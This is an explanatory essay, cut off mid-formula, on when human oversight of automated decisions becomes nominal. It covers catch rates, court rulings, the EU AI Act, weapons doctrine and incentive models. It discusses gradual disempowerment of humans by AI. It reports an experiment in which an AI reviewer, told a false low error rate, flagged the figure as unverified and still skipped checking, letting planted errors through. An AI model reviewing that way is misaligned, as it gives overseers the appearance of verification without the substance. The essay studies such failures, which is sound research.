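# When human oversight of automated decisions becomes nominal

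## What human oversight is for, and how to tell whether it is real

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person approves, monitors or signs what the system produces. Two caseworkers in a benefits office may each sign a form confirming a computer's finding that a claimant owes money. One compares the payslips with the earnings the computer used and agrees with the result before signing. The other signs without opening the file. An auditor reading the two forms a year later cannot tell which caseworker checked.

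A reviewer is anyone who must approve, check, monitor or sign a machine's output. Oversight is nominal when the review step exists in rules or records but rarely changes an outcome that should change. It is substantive when the reviewer has the information, time, skill, authority and motive to catch and correct errors, and does so. Many real arrangements fall in between.

Many laws now rely on human reviewers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Yet Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people who propose oversight as a safeguard typically don't specify what it should involve.

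### Purposes

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a policymaker might have for putting a person into an automated decision. Policymakers rarely say which reason they have in mind, and until they do, nobody can judge whether the person is useful.

The most obvious reason for human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that adding a reviewer can reduce errors and still leave many uncorrected.

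A reviewer may also use discretion, which matters when the machine's answer is right in general but wrong for the person concerned. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

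Human oversight also matters to the person affected by the decision, who may want someone to answer for it. Someone who loses a job or is denied parole has an interest in hearing the reasons and telling their own side. A reviewer who understands the decision and can reopen it serves that interest, while one who can do neither can only rationalise the decision afterwards.

Finally, a reviewer can keep responsibility with humans. Holding reviewers responsible is fair if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But organisations can also hold someone responsible who has none of these. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the machine, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. People in that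 position may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one.

Some of the remaining reasons on the list have little to do with the quality of decisions. A reviewer may slow a process down, preserve a job, or serve as evidence that somebody did something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers now fill this last role. They don't give a count, but if they are right, some oversight is nominal from the start rather than becoming so over time.

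### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a reviewer is there to reduce risk. They reason that to reliably avert a risk, a person must have an available action that would avert it (causal power), know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). They call a reviewer effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

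Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the system or its effects. A factory stop button with a broken wire gives a worker no causal power. A "reject" option in an office program also gives none if rejections go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for no reason.

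Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand. The reviewer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A loan officer who sees the credit score but not the application lacks that knowledge, however experienced they are, and so does an officer who has the whole application but only four seconds to read it.

Self-control is the ability to choose any course of action in a situation and follow through with it. When someone watches a fleet of self-driving cars on a day when nothing happens, their mind will wander, even if they aren't lazy. Lack of sleep also makes the mind wander.

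A reviewer has fitting intentions for the role if they want to reduce risk and give other people's interests due weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly does not. Conflicting incentives are probably a more common problem. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates, and who must also check the hiring software for unfairness, has a reason not to check closely. So does a clerk who has to file a report after every override but not after an approval.

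On this account, a reviewer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective reviewer also has fitting intentions. It follows that the operator in the moral crumple zone is not morally responsible for the outcome, whatever a court decides, because they had no power over it.

The conditions are hard to audit. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because a stop button may be enough in one setting and useless in another. As a result, after any missed error a critic can say the reviewer's knowledge was insufficient. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, calling it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. That test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what harm would have occurred without the reviewer. The two approaches complement each other. An inspector can check the conditions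 before anything goes wrong, and a missing one is strong evidence that the review is nominal. Finding all four in place is weaker evidence that the review is real, because a capable and willing reviewer may still miss things.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before each decision takes effect, as when a program drafts a loan refusal and an officer must confirm it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. A program that trades shares within microseconds leaves its owner out of the loop even if every trade appears on a screen. Crootof and colleagues note that a regulator could put the owner back in the loop by requiring human approval of individual trades.

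These terms describe a person's position in the process, not what the person does there. A reviewer in the loop who approves everything has less influence than one on the loop who steps in twice a year at the right moments. Lawyers and military planners have tried to address this with the standard of meaningful human control, under which a human presence counts only if the person understands and can influence the outcome. Gaube and colleagues describe a "systemic" layer of oversight, where someone studies aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system. That person may never see an individual case in time to change it, but may notice a pattern that case-by-case reviewers could not.

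Reviewers in any of these positions are prone to check less than they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It can mean following a wrong recommendation, or missing a fault because the machine raised no warning. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely with reliable systems, where it is usually rational to attend to other work. Vigilance decrement means that people become worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor a system. It mainly affects people on the loop.

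Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many routine ones. When the same thing happens with warnings, it is usually called alert fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and keep stopping to ask permission. The paper also describes a slower process, in which operators lose the skills they will need when the automation breaks down. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

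### Agreement rate and catch rate

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and leaves the correct decisions alone overrides the machine 16 times and agrees with it 984 times, an agreement rate of 98.4%. A reviewer who approves every decision without looking has an agreement rate of 100%, only 1.6 percentage points higher than the very good reviewer's.

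The override rate is the share of the machine's recommendations or alerts that reviewers reject or change, and the agreement rate is the remaining share. The catch rate is the share of the machine's actual errors that reviewers detect and correct. In the example, the two reviewers' catch rates are 80% and zero.

An 80% catch rate is a generous assumption. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The messages contained planted errors, which researchers insert to measure whether reviewers catch them, and the physicians caught about a quarter to a third. A reviewer who caught a quarter of the 20 errors above would miss 15 and agree with the machine 99.5% of the time.

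| Reviewer of 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong | Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Agreement rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Catches a quarter of errors | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 25% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 16 | 0 | 98.4% | 80% |
| Overrides 16 decisions at random | 0.3 on average | 15.7 on average | 98.4% | 1.6% on average |
| Overrides everything | 20 | 980 | 0% | 100% |

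The reviewer who overrides at random has the same agreement rate as the good reviewer, but does more harm than the one who never looks, because almost every override reverses a correct decision. An override quota for staff could produce this result. The last row shows that a catch rate can mislead too, unless someone also counts the correct decisions the reviewer overturned.

If the machine errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct decisions, then the agreement rate is 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*. When *f* is zero, agreement cannot fall below 1 − *e*. If the machine is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who never overrides a correct decision will agree with it 98% to 100% of the time, whether they catch every error or none.

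How often reviewers agree with a machine shows how well they catch its errors only when its error rate is known from another source. Say an audit shows that a system got 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and its reviewers overrode it 10 times. Even if every override fixed a real error, the reviewers caught at most 5% of the errors. Without the audit, the same 99% agreement would be just as consistent with an excellent machine. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that unchanged approvals may reflect either a strong model or a ceremonial review. They call the second "fictional human oversight" and propose measuring, among other things, how often reviewers detect errors deliberately seeded into their work.

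Catch rates are harder to obtain than agreement rates, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. They are also noisy when errors are rare. With only 20 errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% could by luck catch anywhere from 12 to 19. Catch rates suit only the first purpose of oversight, because when the reviewer's job is to exercise discretion or hear someone out, there may be no correct answer to score against.

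### Gradual disempowerment

A missed error in a benefits office harms one claimant, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that more may be at stake when people keep their formal positions and lose their influence. Economies and states now serve human interests tolerably well, they say, partly because people steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and clerks and soldiers can question or refuse an order. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has depended on people.

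As AI takes over more labour and judgement, institutions depend less on people and face less pressure to keep them content. The authors compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition pushes in the same direction, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that cedes control to AI. Institutions that might have checked each other face the same pressures, and when people lose power in one, they can lose it faster in another. In this scenario, politicians would still pass laws and oversight boards would still meet, but AI systems would advise politicians on what to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and the authors think it could end with humans unable to secure even their basic needs.

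The caseworker who signs without reading is a small example of the mechanism. The state still pays the caseworker, but no longer has someone who might refuse to approve a decision. Better software would not obviously help. If it made no errors, the unread signature would harm no claimant, but a human would still no longer be making the decision.

How far this goes is open to dispute. The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and its authors call for ways to measure how much influence people have lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection weakens the case for the catastrophic end point much more than the case for the early steps, because an office can reduce its review to a formality with software it already owns. Kasneci and Kasneci make a more modest claim that does not depend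 on forecasting a takeover: the gravest failure may be that institutions gradually lose the means to notice and correct their mistakes. They present this as a framework for diagnosis and do not estimate how common the problem is.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about whether reviewers matter comes from several kinds of source. Court rulings and military doctrine set out what counts as human control, and formal models explain why a sensible person might stop checking. Laboratory experiments and tests with planted errors give true catch rates because the researcher knows the right answers, but the conditions are often artificial. Records from welfare offices, police forces, courts and hospitals cover far more decisions but mostly yield override rates, which have the weakness explained above. Leaked logs and insiders can reveal how many seconds a reviewer spent on a case, and internal documents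 sometimes show why an organisation wanted a reviewer. Public inquiries and accident investigations reconstruct in great detail what reviewers knew and did, but only in cases already known to have gone wrong. A false citation in a signed court filing proves that the signer let one error through, but not how many others the signer stopped. Trials of remedies come closest to showing what would make a reviewer catch more errors.

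## What law and military doctrine accept as real human control

Laws and military policies often use an adjective to distinguish real review from nominal review. They require "meaningful" control, "appropriate" judgment or "effective" oversight. These texts, and the rulings that interpret them, establish what institutions require of a reviewer and what an organisation must prove when someone challenges a reviewer's approval. They don't show whether reviewers meet those requirements.

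### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the UK government to require it for every individual attack. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later based the reasoning on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't in control. Because of the second premise, campaigners wanted not just a human presence but also predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time and someone to hold accountable.

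Governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned those two requirements into conditions, called tracking and tracing, that apply to a whole system of people and machines.

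Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a tank, but would call off the strike if a school bus pulled up alongside. A drone that recognises the bus and breaks off is tracking the commander's reasons, while one that can recognise only tanks is not, even if an operator approved the strike ten minutes earlier.

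Tracing means that an investigator can follow the outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the drone's engineers assumed that a skilled operator would judge each target, but the army gave the job to someone with an afternoon's training. That operator assumed that the engineers had made the drone safe. The investigator could identify the people involved, but none of them would have the understanding that tracing requires.

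On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. The two conditions would be hard to apply as a legal test, because designers, commanders and operators may have conflicting reasons, and an inspector would have to know how the system would behave in situations that haven't come up yet.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the design of weapons with autonomous functions "will" let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The earlier version (Department of Defense, 2012) used "shall" instead of "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised that change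 because "shall" indicates a legal obligation, and complained that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

American officials have defended the vagueness. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. There may be hours to deliberate before a strike on a building, but there is no time when a ship's gun has to shoot down incoming missiles. The article describes "meaningful human control" as equally ambiguous. Allies use other wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, there are three formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

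The American clause is about design, so a weapon complies if it allows an operator to exercise judgment, whether or not the operator does. The directive's more specific rules require controls that trained operators can readily understand, that give feedback on the system's status and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. This last rule comes close to the tracking condition, though the directive doesn't use that term.

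The directive does not require a person in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but some supervised systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases against sudden attacks. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense reported that the official behind the update said it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe current practice rather than a requirement.

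Even a weapon that needs a person's approval can fire in a situation that person never judged. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones could hunt for them one by one. An operator selected the group, but nobody has judged the situation in which the drones would now fire. The directive doesn't settle whether the original selection still counts. It is also unclear how the directive's categories, which were designed for weapons, apply to AI-assisted targeting, in which software proposes targets for a person to approve.

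The wording may soon change. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, though no replacement appears to have been published. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It still leaves that phrase undefined, but it would regulate what personnel do rather than what the weapon allows them to do. It would also require a means of intervention, adequate monitoring data for the controllers, and records of how a system selected its targets, which would at least let an investigator check what information the operator had.

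### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The best-known civilian rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

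Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company could try to avoid it by hiring somebody to click "approve". In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance doesn't bind judges, so the limits of "solely" depended on the courts.

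The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held, however, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender couldn't explain the score.

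After SCHUFA, having a person at the end of the process is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how much the machine's output determines the result. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Such a high agreement rate is weak evidence of how well the lenders checked, but it is better evidence of who effectively made the decision, which is what the judges were asking.

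Uber cut off several drivers from its app after its software flagged them for fraud, and the drivers argued that a machine had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialised risk team in Kraków had examined the cases and that two of its members had to agree before an account was closed. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody from the team had spoken to the drivers about the accusations, and Uber had given the court no information about the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge.

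The two courts heard about the same team and procedure. The first accepted the procedure as proof of review, while the second required Uber to show what the reviewers knew and did. In a companion judgment, the appeal court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in allocating work and fares. None of these rulings established how many wrongful accusations the reviewers had caught. A court's finding that review was symbolic means that the company couldn't prove otherwise, which is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that reviewers caught no wrongful accusations.

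### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the product. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients.

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

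Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system or override it in a particular case, and stop it safely. For a hiring tool, this could mean that a recruiter can see which kinds of CV the software reads badly, find out why it ranked a candidate low, and invite that candidate anyway.

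Under paragraph 5, the strictest, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators may waive this requirement in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, which would remove the protection in some of the places where a false match would do the most harm.

Most of these clauses concern what Sterz and colleagues would call causal power and epistemic access. They deal much less with the overseer's motivation to use that power and access. A provider can warn a recruiter about automation bias, but a recruiter who is aware of the bias may still not resist it, and the provider has no say over the recruiter's workload. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as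 well as the necessary support", as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain for hospitals in *The EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't say how many cases an hour are compatible with "necessary support". Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026, and in June Dennstädt and colleagues were still advising hospitals to prepare for that date, citing a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. McClune's column from this November, *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026), gives December 2027 as the date for most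 global companies. Until the duties apply, organisations can use Article 14 to see what to prepare for, but no court can penalise them for ignoring it.

### British and American rules on who must decide

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new wording makes a token reviewer harder to defend, but the Act also loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make many significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people and let them contest the result with a human. The tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data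 such as health records. Companies therefore have less reason to add a token reviewer, because they can often automate openly.

Several American states allow only clinicians to deny health insurance coverage on grounds of medical necessity. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse determination.

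These three laws apply to refusals and let insurers automate approvals, so they require a reviewer where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment. They also describe the reviewer's work in more detail than the word "meaningful" does. But none of them sets a minimum time per case, and the doctors who signed denials in bulk at the insurer Cigna were already licensed. To enforce the California law, a regulator would need to find out whether the clinician considered the patient's history, which a signed form can't prove.

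### Whether a legal duty helps

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. The rest either stress that officials keep their discretion or ask for some form of meaningful human input. Green found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Second, the policies accept an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, which gives governments a reason to adopt faulty tools and someone junior to blame when the tools fail, and can legitimise the systems the policies were meant to restrain.

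The survey is better evidence of what the policies say than of their effects. Green gathered recent laws and guidance along with documents on controversial American risk-assessment tools, so the 41 policies aren't a random sample. Nor can we tell from a policy's text whether an agency would have dropped an algorithm without it. The first flaw is a claim about human performance that experiments can test. If the claim is true, the second flaw is hard to avoid. Green would still allow human review, but he would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight with evidence before using either.

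Crootof and colleagues attribute the mistake to a way of reasoning among policymakers that they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see that machines are consistent but miss context, while people understand context but are inconsistent, so they add a person to the machine and expect the strengths of both. But the combination has problems of its own. A doctor who would notice an odd result when working alone may miss it on the fortieth screen of software output, and the handover between person and machine creates errors that neither would make separately. Crootof and colleagues do not oppose having a person there, but they want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its design, staffing and workload, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They used the 2021 draft of the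 AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act partly addresses their criticism by requiring that overseers be given training, authority and support.

Defenders of these duties can accept much of this and still want them in law. Without Article 22, the Uber drivers would have had no ground for asking who had reviewed their cases, and Uber would not have had to answer. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to disclose information that the appeal judges had required. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, makes a similar case for weapons. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law. A vague standard also has some use, because a company can satisfy a fixed checklist by filling in a form, while a judge who asks whether review was meaningful can examine how the review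 was done.

The Amsterdam case supports the defenders on this point, but it also shows how much enforcement depends on someone bringing a challenge. The drivers had organisations supporting them, yet they initially lost and waited until 2023 for a ruling. Someone who doesn't know that software turned them down is unlikely to sue at all. A legal duty is most useful when it makes organisations keep evidence that an outsider can check, such as who reviewed a case, what they saw and how long they took, but most rules now in force leave that record-keeping to the organisation.

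## Models of why checking declines

A law can require that a reviewer have authority and training, but a reviewer who has both may still stop checking. Economists, mathematicians and engineers have proposed several explanations that don't depend on laziness or bad faith. Each is a model that rests on assumptions that may not fit a particular office.

### Time per case

Suppose an agency employs 20 reviewers who each work seven hours a day, for a combined 504,000 seconds. If the agency's software produces 10,000 decisions a day, the reviewers have about 50 seconds for each one. If the volume grows tenfold, they have about 5. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the team can review 1,680 cases a day, which is 17% of the original volume and less than 2% of the larger one.

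*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on reviewer capacity as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or skim them all. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If the workload grows 30% a year and there is no other hiring, doubling the staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

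The argument applies to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Naito excludes a hospital that reads its own patients' scans, which has more control over its volume. An institution could also avoid overload if its capacity grew by a higher percentage than its workload. But capacity can also shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review and finds that reviewers may offer less of their time as papers become easier to produce.

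Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites some evidence that time matters. When patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

One response is to have software do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the checking system has the same weaknesses as the system it checks, both miss the same errors, and the share of work that appears verified can stay the same while reliability falls.

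### What a check is worth

Reviewers with plenty of time may still not check. A check pays for itself only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Say a check costs $5, catches 80% of errors and prevents a loss of $500 each time it catches one. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents $20 of loss on average. At an error rate of 1.25% it prevents $5, and below that rate it costs more than it saves.

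A more accurate machine can lead to more uncaught errors if reviewers stop checking its decisions. With an error rate of 5%, 10,000 cases contain 500 errors, and reviewers who check every case miss 100 of them. With an error rate of 1.2%, checking costs more than it saves, so reviewers stop and all 120 errors get through. The total cost of checks and missed errors still falls from $100,000 to $60,000, so stopping the checks is a reasonable choice for an organisation that pays for both.

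Usually, though, different people pay for the checks and the errors. A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss from an error, perhaps through a reprimand, has only $50 at stake, so for that reviewer checking breaks even at an error rate of 12.5%.

| Machine's error rate | Average loss that a $5 check prevents | Part of it that a reviewer with a one-tenth share would have borne |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 | $8 |
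| 12.5% | $50 | $5 |
| 5% | $20 | $2 |
| 1.25% | $5 | $0.50 |
| 0.5% | $2 | $0.20 |

The employer's share of the loss matters in the same way. If a wrongly accused claimant bears $400 of the loss and the agency $100, the agency breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%. Between 1.25% and 6.25%, a check would save the two together more than it costs, but the agency has no financial reason to ask for one. Checking also burdens some reviewers more than others. A reviewer with a daily quota may fall behind by reading a file carefully, while one without a quota loses little.

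*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a conflict of interest between workers and their institution. Each worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In the paper's main example, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The workers are rational and have no automation bias, yet some check so little that the institution is worse off than before it introduced AI. In the model, delegating is worthwhile either for every task or for none, so a small improvement in the software can suddenly move a worker from doing everything by hand to approving everything unread.

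Bonuses for accuracy become expensive as machines improve. If a reviewer earns a bonus for every correct final decision, checking helps them only when the machine is wrong. If a check costs the reviewer $5 and catches 80% of errors, the bonus has to be $62.50 per decision to make checking worthwhile when the machine errs 10% of the time, $625 at 1% and $6,250 at 0.1%. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain checking grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. Other schemes based only on accuracy also require payments that rise without limit, though perhaps more slowly. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the machine was right in most of the cases they cover.

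Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who described a version of this result earlier, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying the AI, relying on it entirely or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also presents a model in which people make less effort as AI gets more accurate. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a known share of cases and paying reviewers who catch them, so the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the machine fails. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. The theorems also assume reviewers care only about pay and effort. Someone who takes pride in the work or feels sorry for the claimant would need a smaller bonus.

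### A test on AI reviewers

Reviewers can choose how long to check a case, whereas the break-even formula treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the machine's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best amount of checking always leaves undetected errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the machine errs 2% or 20% of the time. A more accurate machine therefore reduces checking time without making the finished drafts more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops.

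All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. A reviewer who thinks it is a tenth of its real value may let through up to ten times as many errors as one who knows the rate. No one can learn the rate without checking. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Lijo tested some of these predictions by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs on company finances that another AI had drafted. Some drafts contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the original figures, but under its instructions each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking a whole brief took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

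When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in about half, and at 10% and above it always checked every line. This fits the break-even formula better than it fits Lijo's own model, which predicts a gradual increase in checking.

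In another trial, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when it was given the real rate. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

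The experiment shows that a reviewer that follows the break-even calculation can fail badly if it has the wrong error rate. As Lijo acknowledges, this is weak evidence about people. The instructions gave the AI all the costs and it did the arithmetic, whereas a caseworker rarely knows what a missed error costs.

### Reviewers in a queue

So far the cost of a check has been fixed. In an office with a backlog it rises, because every other case waits while a reviewer examines one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives tasks at random times and has limited hours to deal with them. An AI system drafts each task almost instantly, and a person reviews the draft. After *r* hours of review, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is

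p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr).

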